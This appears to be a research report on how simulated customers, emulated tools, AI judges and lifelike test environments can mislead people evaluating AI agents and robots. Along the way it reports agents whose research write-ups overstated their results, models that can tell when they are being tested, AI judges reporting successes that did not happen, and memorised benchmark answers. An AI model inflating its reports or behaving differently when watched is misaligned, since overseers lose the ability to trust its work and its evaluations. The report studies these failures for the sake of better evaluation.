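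"Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (Epoch AI, October 2026) compared agents' reports with measured results. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both models' write-ups overstated what they had found.

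Epoch AI knew how large the gain should have been, so it could see that the reports were inflated. Most reviewers have no such figure. *AI Agents Can't Yet Do Open-Ended AI Research* points out that most tests of research agents use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify, while real research often isn't like that. Reviewers who can measure less have to rely more on the write-up. Epoch AI's result doesn't show how many readers would have believed the reports, though, and specialists may be hard to fool. In two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), agents did all the engineering for unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

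The returns agent might report that it resolved 94 of 100 test cases. The reviewer can check that count, but even a correct count would depend on who the test customers were.

### Simulated customers

Hiring people to play customers is slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model instead. In τ-bench, a widely used test, a model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop. It receives instructions such as "return the shoes but keep the jacket" and chats with the agent, which can look up and change records in a database. A program then checks whether the final database is correct. The transcripts look like customer service conversations, and the score looks objective.

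Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced simulated customers with 451 people and kept the agent, the 165 tasks and the scoring the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models tried as customers, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. A company that relied on that higher figure would expect about 220 failures per 1,000 conversations with people, when the actual number would be about 360.

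The simulated customers were too agreeable. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulated customers tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers before the agent asked. When something went wrong, they often tried another approach where a person would complain. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent. By contrast, agents succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained specially to imitate people than they did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions rather than to realism.

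They also measured how closely each simulator resembled people in style, and how far its success rates were from the human ones across easier and harder tasks. GPT-4o had one of the least human styles (31.5 out of 100) but the smallest error in success rates (9.6 percentage points). Qwen3-235B had the most human style (60.8) and a larger error (11.7 points). Across the 16 simulators with detailed results in the paper, human style and error had a correlation of about −0.33, so the simulators that sounded more human were a little more accurate on average. With 16 models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

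Zhou and colleagues tried to make one simulator more lifelike by giving GPT-5-mini a new prompt based on what they had learned about real customers. In a test on 50 tasks, some of its behaviour became more human, but its error in success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. This was a small trial of a single prompt, but a reviewer who compared the two sets of transcripts might well have preferred the version with the less accurate success rates.

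An average can hide errors that run in opposite directions. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's shopping tasks five times each with a simulated customer and chose 18 of them, three at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%. The agent's average success rate on these tasks was 50% with the simulated customer and 45.2% with people in the United States, only about 5 points lower. The differences were larger at some levels of difficulty. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer but succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

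Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how Seshadri and colleagues chose them. An agent that succeeds at a task 13% of the time will fail five times in a row about half the time, so some tasks in the 0% group were probably ones the agent could sometimes complete. This does not explain the overestimate on the moderate tasks, which matters more for safety.

The simulated customer also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English, close to its average with simulated customers, but with only 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among speakers aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between participants in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were not statistically significant. A reviewer reading a transcript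 in fluent standard English cannot tell from it that the agent does worse with customers who write differently.

Changing the simulated customer can change the score as much as changing the agent would. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on which model played the customer. Seshadri and colleagues found a smaller range, from 67.0% to 75.9%, with four simulators and an older agent. A developer could choose the simulator that gives the highest score without altering the agent or writing anything false.

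An agent's success rate doesn't show which simulated customer plays its part more faithfully. On a set of telephone-company tasks, the agent scored 94.7% with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, but *UserProxyBench* rated Claude Sonnet 4.6 at only 0.474 for faithfulness and GPT-4.1-mini at 0.737. The simulated customers' most common fault was giving information away too early, and conversations with this fault had a success rate only 4 percentage points lower than those without it. Pursuing the wrong goal was much rarer, but the success rate was about 52 points lower when it happened.

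This result fits poorly with the "easy mode" explanation. If volunteering information made the agent's job easier, conversations with early disclosure should have gone better, but they went very slightly worse. The comparison is only observational, though. Complicated tasks give customers more to disclose early and are also harder for the agent, so the averages could hide a real benefit. Zhou and colleagues did not isolate the effect of early disclosure either, so their evidence that simulated customers raise success rates is stronger than their explanation of why.

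Some evidence also supports the use of simulated users. *MirrorBench* (2026) describes the SimulatorArena study, in which simulators with profiles of particular users ranked AI assistants much as people did. The study covered only mathematics tutoring and help with writing documents. As with world models, a correct ranking does not guarantee correct success rates.

The human comparisons also have limits. The people in these studies were paid to act out instructions and did not really have the problems they described. Zhou and colleagues also found that people considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures. Both studies used τ-bench's scoring for human and simulated customers, so the difference between the two groups' rates is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

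### Invented tools and documents

In τ-bench, a language model simulates only the customer. The database is an ordinary program, so an agent that looks up a nonexistent order gets an error. Other test environments save work by having a language model write the tool's responses too. If the agent asks for order 58211, the model produces a plausible order with a date, a price and a delivery address. It may do this even if the agent mistyped the number. The transcript then shows a successful refund where the real system would have returned an error.

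The mistake would be hard to spot because every line is consistent with the one before. The same applies to invented emails and policy documents. A real company's files contain duplicates, outdated rules and messages that make sense only to people who know about last week's meeting. A model asked for "a typical returns policy" is likely to write a clear one, so an agent can follow it without having to work out which of two conflicting policies applies.

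*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used one language model to imitate an agent's tools and another to look for dangerous behaviour by the agent. People who checked the results judged that 68.8% of the failures identified would also be failures in the real world. Like the hazard scenes that the Gemini Robotics team generated, such an environment is useful for finding problems, but the 68.8% does not show how many failures the imitated tools concealed. The next section explains how agent-written code can hide defects in a similar way.

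### Tests that look like tests

Simulated customers and documents can also be too crude. An agent that can tell it is in a test may behave differently there, so its good conduct will not predict much. Signs might include an email address at example.com, a customer with no history before this morning or a temptation that is too convenient.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to estimate the probability that each was a test. On the same measure of discrimination that Steyvers and colleagues used, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

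On these figures, people recognised tests better than any of the models did, so a reviewer's sense that a setting looks fake has some value. But the models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at this than people. A model may also rely on clues that a reviewer misses, such as a pattern of phrasing, much as slight lighting errors seem to have misled the robot policies Jain and colleagues tested.

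The models in that study were also asked directly whether they were looking at a test. An agent processing a refund gets no such question, and it may carry on as usual even if it suspects a test. The company therefore cannot work out from the detection rate alone how much its results are inflated. It would have to vary the signs of testing while keeping the task the same, and see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

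Removing those signs by adding typing errors, half-remembered order numbers and impatient customers might keep the agent from recognising the test, but it would also make the transcripts more persuasive to the reviewer. Yet GPT-5-mini's success rates became less accurate when Zhou and colleagues made it behave more like a real customer, so the company would still need some conversations with people to find out whether the new simulated customers were better than the old ones.

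## How automated verdicts replace checking

The warehouse reviewer has no time to watch 2,000 rollouts and read thousands of refund conversations, so they will probably start from the pass or fail that a program or another AI model gave each one. Unlike fluent text, a verdict can influence a reviewer who reads nothing, because it makes reading seem unnecessary. A reviewer can therefore rely too much on a verdict even when it is only an unpolished green dot in a spreadsheet.

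In *Automation*, a report to NASA on computer aids like those in aircraft, Skitka distinguishes two errors that this over-reliance, or automation bias, can cause. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the aid did not detect it. In a commission error, people follow the aid's advice without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. A pass mark can lead to both errors because it is both the absence of an alarm and a recommendation to approve.

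### Attention in a simulated cockpit

In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for dangerous readings. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka's team told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments never were. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

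| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, although their instruments contradicted every one. Overestimating the aid's accuracy doesn't explain this, since on average they put it at about 82% when it was 94%. A reviewer who complains that the AI judge makes many mistakes may therefore still approve whatever it passes.

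The aid still helped overall. With it, people gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. If people kept using it the same way, it would do more harm than good once it failed on more than about a fifth of events. But this calculation counts all errors equally, which a safety reviewer can't do.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments of this kind and attributes their results to divided attention. When people have several tasks, the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, so people monitor the automation less. In Skitka's experiment, the joystick needed constant attention and the aid was already monitoring the gauges, so the gauges were the obvious task to neglect.

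People can also look at the evidence and still miss a problem. They may notice a reading that contradicts the automated aid but trust the aid anyway, or look straight at the reading without taking it in. Requiring reviewers to open every clip would prevent only the simplest failure, which is not looking.

### Checking an AI's suggestions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, as recent evidence of automation bias. Participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves to control the errors. Each participant checked ten suggestions, but only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

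Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter a correction rejected fewer suggestions, both incorrect and correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. Review software can easily make reviewers more lenient in the same way if approving a run takes one click and overruling a pass requires a written reason.

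Participants who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics and were less accurate overall. But more than half of the suggestions were wrong, which favoured sceptics. With an aid that is right 94% of the time, sceptics might have lost more by rejecting good suggestions than they gained by catching bad ones. Beck and colleagues had attitude data for only 1,230 of the participants. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did showing people three wrong suggestions at the start.

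Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the definitions they had been given. By analogy, the warehouse reviewer would probably notice a verdict attached to the wrong robot, but might miss that the judge had misapplied the rule on safe distances. Because every participant received suggestions, the experiment can't show how many of these errors people would have made without them.

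### Code that passed its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people supervising an AI agent that writes software. Thirty-six participants who knew some Python each had the agent write six short functions. Two were correct, two had a silent defect and two had a visible one. Automated checks passed the functions with silent defects and failed those with visible defects, adding a comment that exposed the problem. Participants could hand in their work only after it passed, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

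Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with available results. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed the defect than when they missed it, at 4.30 against 4.12 in the first round of three tasks and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second. A manager could therefore learn little about the quality of a review by asking how confident the reviewer was.

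Most participants did not simply accept the pass. The table shows how far they got with the silent defects.

| Stage reached | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Had a silent defect | 71 |
| Participant checked something beyond the automated result | 65 |
| Participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
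| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The largest drop, from 65 to 40, came from people whose checks were not specific to the task, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the function was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example might not have revealed this, but testing one charge with an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero.

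Participants relied on the automated result alone in only six cases. In the others, they also did some checking of their own, but the automated pass may have made a weak check seem sufficient. One participant ran some tests as well as the automated checks and reported that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Every participant had the automated checks, so the study doesn't show how many defects people would have caught without a verdict.

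Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair.

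A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a correct function came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others, with success rates from 8% to 75%. If the effect is real, a reviewer who has just seen the robot hit a shelf will examine the next clip closely, then relax after one good run.

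Participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, compared with 28% in the first. They had seen their first-round results by then, and several said this made them check more carefully. They had also had more practice, so the feedback may not explain all of the improvement.

Requiring a person's approval doesn't guarantee that the person checks the work. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested CoSLR, a system in which AI agents draft a literature review and a researcher must approve the work at three points. After about 15 minutes with it, 22 of 63 users (35%) rated their trust in its summaries "without additional human checking" at 4 or 5 out of 5. Some of them may have meant no checking beyond the three approvals. Islam and colleagues did not observe whether users checked anything or measure how accurate the summaries were, so the trust may have been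 deserved. More usefully, they note that a single confirmation satisfies each approval point. A recorded approval therefore shows only that somebody clicked, which is much less than a safety sign-off is supposed to show.

### Rejecting sound advice

People also ignore correct automated advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public. Participants made an identification, received AI advice, and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time, and cadets did so 3.9% of the time. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice.

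This may be partly because participants had already given an answer before they saw the verdict, and people tend to stick to what they have said. A reviewer who sees the verdict beside the clip has no earlier answer to defend and may be more inclined to follow it. Getting people to decide first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which a later section covers.

Overruling a correct automated verdict is a cautious mistake only when the verdict is a pass, because it delays a safe robot. A reviewer who overrules a correct fail, perhaps because the clip looks fine, approves a dangerous robot.

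Evidence of automation bias also varies with the participants. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), five of the studies that found automation bias used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Three studies of specialists doing realistic versions of their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, and four more found none. But Parasuraman and Manzey reported complacency in experts as well as novices. Workload could account for some of the difference, in which case a specialist reviewer might be fairly safe from automation bias with 20 runs to judge but not with 2,000.

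### AI judges that score rollouts

AI models increasingly decide whether robots pass tests by watching videos of them. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran eight robot policies in a world model and had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, score the rollouts from 0 to 5. A 5 meant the robot had completed its task, and a 2 meant it had approached the right object without handling it. The policies' average scores correlated at 0.989 with their results on RoboArena, a benchmark that uses real robots.

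The judge nevertheless scored rollouts too high, by about one point on average across the roughly 100 that people also scored. In some cases it gave a 4 or 5 when the scene had barely changed, and described a success that was not in the video. A constant error doesn't affect the correlation, but if the warehouse company approved any policy that averaged 4, it could approve one that people would have given a 3.

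Parts of the procedure may make this over-scoring worse, although Jeon and colleagues did not test this. The judge received one frame per second, so a brief collision could fall between frames. It also scored the two halves of each 30-second run separately, and the higher score counted. Taking the higher score is a reasonable way to measure progress, but it gives the judge two chances to report a success that did not happen. If the judge wrongly passed 10% of failed halves, and its errors were independent, it would pass 19% of failed runs.

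Under the scoring guide, a run also received a 3 if the world model broke down just as the robot touched the object, so that the robot would not be penalized for the world model's error. This rule is fair for ranking policies, but when the score is used for a sign-off, the robot gets credit for a run whose outcome nobody saw.

The developers of *GigaWorld-1* trained their own judge on the human scores from 0 to 3 that an earlier section described. On more than 5,000 videos, it gave exactly the same score as people 87.8% of the time and was within one point 99.2% of the time. Exact agreement can be high by chance if most videos deserve similar scores, so they also reported a weighted kappa, which corrects for this:

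κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of videos that people scored i and the judge scored j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The trained judge got 0.73, which is good but less impressive than 87.8% sounds. The published figures imply that scores had a standard deviation of only about half a point, so many would have matched by chance.

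Training on human scores probably helped. When the developers asked a general-purpose model to rate how realistically the robot and objects interacted, its ratings correlated at −0.11 with the human scores. They concluded that such models can't yet judge physical realism reliably, which fits the poor results of the AI judges in *Physion-Eval*. The trained judge also explains each score, but the 87.8% measures only the scores, and a reviewer who reads a sensible explanation still hasn't checked the verdict.

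### Agreement with people and agreement with reality

An AI judge can agree with people on nearly every run and still miss most of the robot's failures. In the difficult crossing from earlier sections, the robot fails 600 of 2,000 runs, but only 120 of those failures are visible on video. People who watched with perfect care would mark those 120 runs as failures and pass the other 1,880. An AI judge that caught only half of the visible failures would agree with them on 1,940 runs, or 97%, but would catch only 60 of the 600 failures. It would also put the robot's success rate at 97%, when the true rate is 70%.

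Even perfect agreement with people would leave the estimate at 94%. To get closer to the truth, the company needs information from outside the video, such as recordings of what a real robot did after the same commands.

The people who scored runs for *GigaWorld-1* had such recordings, but the judge received only the generated video and a prompt about the task. A generated video doesn't show whether a real robot succeeded, so the judge must have learned patterns that tend to go with a correct outcome, such as steady objects or an easy task. Those patterns may not hold for a new policy or world model. Jeon and colleagues have stronger evidence because they compared their final scores with real robots, but they compared average scores for eight policies, not the verdicts on individual runs.

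Adding a second AI model to check the first may not solve the problem. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had AI models look for security flaws in software using notes from a program-analysis tool, some of which had been falsified. False assurances that a safeguard existed lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False reports that a safeguard was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the safeguard and find it.

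If AI judges of rollouts behave similarly, a second judge would be more likely to correct a false fail than a false pass, even though false passes are the greater safety risk. Having one model verify each note in a separate step recovered 12 percentage points of accuracy. Another model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance.

### When the video supports the verdict

Polish and automation bias could make each other worse. A visible glitch in a video, such as a box sinking into the floor, gives a reviewer a reason to question an automated pass. A convincing video removes that reason, so the reviewer may accept the verdict without checking further. This is an inference from separate findings, as no published experiment appears to have varied both the polish of a rollout and the presence of a verdict.

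An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Of 100 unsafe runs that the judge has wrongly passed, 50 look odd in a crude environment but only 10 do in a polished one. If the reviewer investigates 80% of the passes that look odd and 10% of the rest, they investigate 45 of the unsafe runs in the crude environment and 17 in the polished one. The reviewer would also waste more time in the crude environment, because some correctly passed runs would look odd too. An investigation would help only if it went beyond watching the clip again, for example by examining the robot's commands or repeating the run with a real robot.

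The reviewer may also count the same evidence twice. The judge based its pass on the same video the reviewer finds convincing, so the pass and the video are not independent reasons to approve the robot. If a judge and a reviewer each missed 20% of failures for unrelated reasons, only 4% of failures would get past both, but the full 20% would if both missed them because the video didn't show them.

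*Looks Fine to Me* partly supports this inference, since its participants often missed defects when nothing looked wrong. But they had to deal with the visible failures to continue, so the study doesn't show how they would have treated a strange-looking result that had passed. Chen and colleagues' experiment with AI auditors is a reason to doubt the inference, because more elaborate accounts of checking made those auditors stricter. Polish also can't affect the decision if the reviewer never opens the clips.

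An experiment could settle much of this by showing reviewers plain and polished versions of the same unsafe runs that the judge wrongly passed, with and without the judge's verdict. If the inference is right, reviewers should catch fewer of the unsafe runs when they are polished, and the drop should be larger when reviewers see the verdict.

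## Cases in which convincing tests did not carry over

Without such an experiment, the closest thing to field evidence is the history of tests that people relied on and that later proved misleading. The relevant facts in each case are what reviewers saw, what the test environment left out, what happened outside it, and whether the test's appearance caused people to trust it. Public records often include most of these facts, but very little about appearance.

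### Robots that slid along walls

In 2019, researchers competed in the AI Habitat Challenge to build the best navigation policy. The contest ran entirely in Habitat, a photorealistic simulator that loads 3D scans of real buildings. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) asked whether a policy that did better in the simulator would also do better on a robot. They scanned a real room with cardboard obstacles, loaded the scan into Habitat, and had nine policies of their own attempt the same routes in both the real and simulated rooms, 45 times each.

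All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation under settings close to the challenge's, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely.

Much of the difference came from what Habitat did when a robot hit something. A real robot's bump sensors made it stop. In Habitat, the robot slid along the obstacle and carried on, so a policy that steered badly near walls could still arrive. Sliding also improved a second score, called success weighted by path length (SPL):

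SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs, Sᵢ is 1 if run i succeeded and 0 if not, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest possible route and pᵢ is the length of the route the robot took. A robot that reaches its goal by a 12.5-metre route when the shortest is 10 metres scores 0.8. Habitat measured each move as a straight line from its start to its end. If the robot slid round a corner, that line passed through the wall, so the robot got credit for a shortcut that no real robot could take.

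Kadian and colleagues measured how well the simulator predicted reality. Their measure, the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient, is the Pearson correlation from an earlier section, calculated across policies. They then turned sliding off and retested the same policies in the simulator.

| Measure | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
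| Pairs of policies in the wrong order by SPL, of 36 | 9 | 5 |

Habitat rendered the same room in both conditions, so visual fidelity did not change. Predictive validity rose sharply because simulated collisions became more like those in the real room.

The improved figures are probably slightly inflated. Kadian and colleagues chose the new setting from 22 combinations of sliding and simulated movement errors because it gave the highest correlation with their real runs, and did not confirm it with new real runs. With nine policies, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the original correlations of 0.18 and 0.603 are both very uncertain.

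Their results look milder than their claim that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world. The three policies trained with sliding on averaged 0.61 for SPL in the real room, compared with 0.55 for the six trained with it off. The three had also trained without simulated movement errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. Still, sliding seems to have harmed the test more than the policies. When tested with sliding on, three policies scored 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 in the simulated room, and a reviewer would have called them equal. In the real room they scored 0.58, 0.61 and 0.74.

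Better scans did help, since the correlation fell by 23% when Kadian and colleagues deleted 5% of the triangles in the scanned surfaces. The missing triangles would have left holes in the policies' camera images, which fits the earlier evidence that poor images can spoil a test of a camera-based policy.

In this case, researchers saw near-perfect scores in lifelike simulated rooms, but the simulator let robots slide along obstacles instead of stopping on contact, and real robots did worse. The study doesn't show that the lifelike rooms caused anyone to trust the scores. Sliding was a default because it lets people steer smoothly, and Kadian and colleagues list other simulators with the same default. One was DeepMind Lab, whose graphics look like a video game's, so photorealism isn't needed to explain why people left the setting on.

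Truong and colleagues found that a simulator without leg physics produced a better policy for robot dogs than one with detailed physics. They attribute this to the detailed physics running slowly, which gave policies less practice, and to the policies learning to depend on details that the simulator had wrong. They found the same pattern in two simulators and with three models of robot.

Leaving out the legs did little harm because the policy chose only where to go, and a separate controller moved the real robot's legs. Sliding did more harm because it removed the penalty for the policy's mistakes. In the warehouse, a simulator could probably ignore how the robot's motors work, but it would need to penalize the robot for brushing against a shelf. Neither study tested whether prettier images help or mislead people; Truong and colleagues varied the physics.

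Later researchers mostly turned sliding off. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) did so and also counted any run with more than 40 collisions as a failure. By the time of *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025), this was common practice, although Habitat still had sliding on by default. That study checked several published programs and found that one, FGPrompt, still trained and tested with sliding on. Settings can be spread over several configuration files, so even someone who reads the code may struggle to tell which ones an experiment used.

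### Starliner's separate tests

In December 2019, Boeing launched its Starliner capsule without a crew on a test flight to the International Space Station. The capsule's clock was off by 11 hours, so its thrusters did not fire as planned and it missed the correct orbit. Starliner's software was not an AI agent, but Boeing faced a problem similar to the warehouse company's, because it had to decide whether the software was safe before using it on a real mission.

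A joint review by NASA and Boeing initially examined two coding errors and an unexpected loss of communication with the ground. It also identified organisational problems in Boeing's work. When the review ended, NASA reported 80 recommendations.

Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems* describes two gaps in the testing. Boeing had tested the mission in short pieces instead of running it once from launch to docking. It had also tested the software with an emulator, a program that imitates hardware, in place of the capsule's service module. The emulator was flawed, and the tests missed a second defect that could have destroyed the spacecraft.

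Testing a system one stage at a time can miss errors that arise between stages. If engineers set the clock correctly for a test that begins halfway through a mission, the software can pass even if it would have picked up the wrong time after a real launch. The warehouse company would have the same problem if it began every rollout by giving the robot its exact position. The robot might pass hundreds of separate crossings, then fail on a real shift because small errors in its position estimate had built up over several hours.

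An emulator creates a different gap. If it accepts a command that the real hardware would reject or carry out differently, the software passes for the wrong reason. More tests with the same emulator would repeat the mistake. The review recommended a start-to-finish test before each flight, with as much real flight hardware as possible. This would address both gaps, since the real clock would have to run through the whole mission and the software would have to deal with real equipment.

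The people who approved the flight therefore had results from separate tests that left out the transitions between mission stages, and from an emulator used in place of the real service module. The flight exposed the clock error. The record doesn't show that appearance played any part. People might trust an emulator that gives plausible answers, much as they trust a fluent imitation of a software tool, but coding errors, incomplete tests and organisational problems are enough to explain what happened.

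Starliner's later history also shows why one set of repairs shouldn't be treated as a general cure. *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that after the spacecraft's first crewed flight, in 2024, investigators found hardware failures, cultural problems and gaps in qualification, the process of showing that equipment is fit to fly. These problems were different from the clock error, so they don't show that the 2020 recommendations failed.

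### Real coding tasks with unreliable scores

SWE-bench, a test of AI coding released in 2023, uses real issues that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects and developers later fixed, so it has no simulated world that could look fake. For each task, an AI model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix. After the model edits the code, hidden tests check whether the changes solve the problem without breaking anything else.

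OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, but found that some tests were too specific and many task descriptions too vague. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in 2024 it released 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers then widely used the score to show how well their models could program.

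Careful review had missed serious flaws in some SWE-bench Verified tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

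| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demanded particular details that a correct solution did not need | 35.5% |
| Tests checked for features that the task did not mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

One task was to make a program use Python's type hints when drawing diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original developer had chosen but the task description didn't include, so a model that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. Another task described one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed because of the other two.

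The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, although The Decoder, a news site, reported it as the figure for the whole benchmark. OpenAI had picked tasks that were hard for o3, and flawed tasks would naturally be common among them. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be flawed. The true share could be higher, because nobody audited those tasks in the same way.

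If no model could solve the 82 flawed tasks (16.4% of the total) without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best reported score was already 80.9%. A reviewer could easily have attributed the missing 19 points to the models' limits, when bad tests might have caused most of the gap.

The tasks and their solutions were public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task did not clearly ask for, and identified the software version that introduced it. Those 31 tasks add 6.2 percentage points to a score, about as much as the best score rose in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%).

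Both problems came from the authenticity that made the benchmark attractive. The original developers wrote many of the tests to check their own fix and had no reason to make them fair to different solutions. The tasks were public because they came from real open-source work. An invented task with a private solution might look less convincing but give a more accurate score.

Bad tests make a model look less capable than it is, while memorised answers make it look more capable. An inflated score is the greater danger for someone deciding whether to use a coding agent. But when someone is checking whether a model has a dangerous capability, a score that is too low could be worse, because they might release the model with too few safeguards.

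Reviewers saw scores on real tasks that experts had vetted, but the benchmark lacked fair grading and protection against leaks. Its scores became a poor guide to progress in programming outside the benchmark. OpenAI's audit does not show whether people trusted the benchmark because its tasks were authentic. Authenticity and expert review are sensible reasons to trust a test, so some of this trust may have been reasonable given what people knew in 2024.

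The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might have had a commercial motive, since memorised answers can make rival models, especially open ones, look better. That is possible, but OpenAI also published evidence against its own model, and anyone can read the flawed tests it described. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but has since audited that benchmark too, after leading models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

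### Recalls of self-driving cars

Official records of recent self-driving recalls describe the failures better than they describe the tests that came before them. They don't establish another case in which a convincing simulation misled reviewers, but they show how hard such cases can be to find.

In May 2025, an e-scooter rider hit a stationary vehicle operated by Zoox, a robotaxi company, and fell beside it. The vehicle then began to move but did not touch the rider. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the company changed the software, tested it in simulations and with real vehicles, and released the update 13 days after the collision. The report describes no later failure of that fix, so it gives no reason to think the simulations misled anyone.

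Waymo recalled cars that stopped for school buses with flashing lights but sometimes set off again too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an August 2025 update that changed how the cars predicted what others would do. The updated software could wrongly classify a car as blocking the bus and move it out of the way. Waymo installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November, after what it called "successful validation", but did not state whether that meant simulation, track tests or something else.

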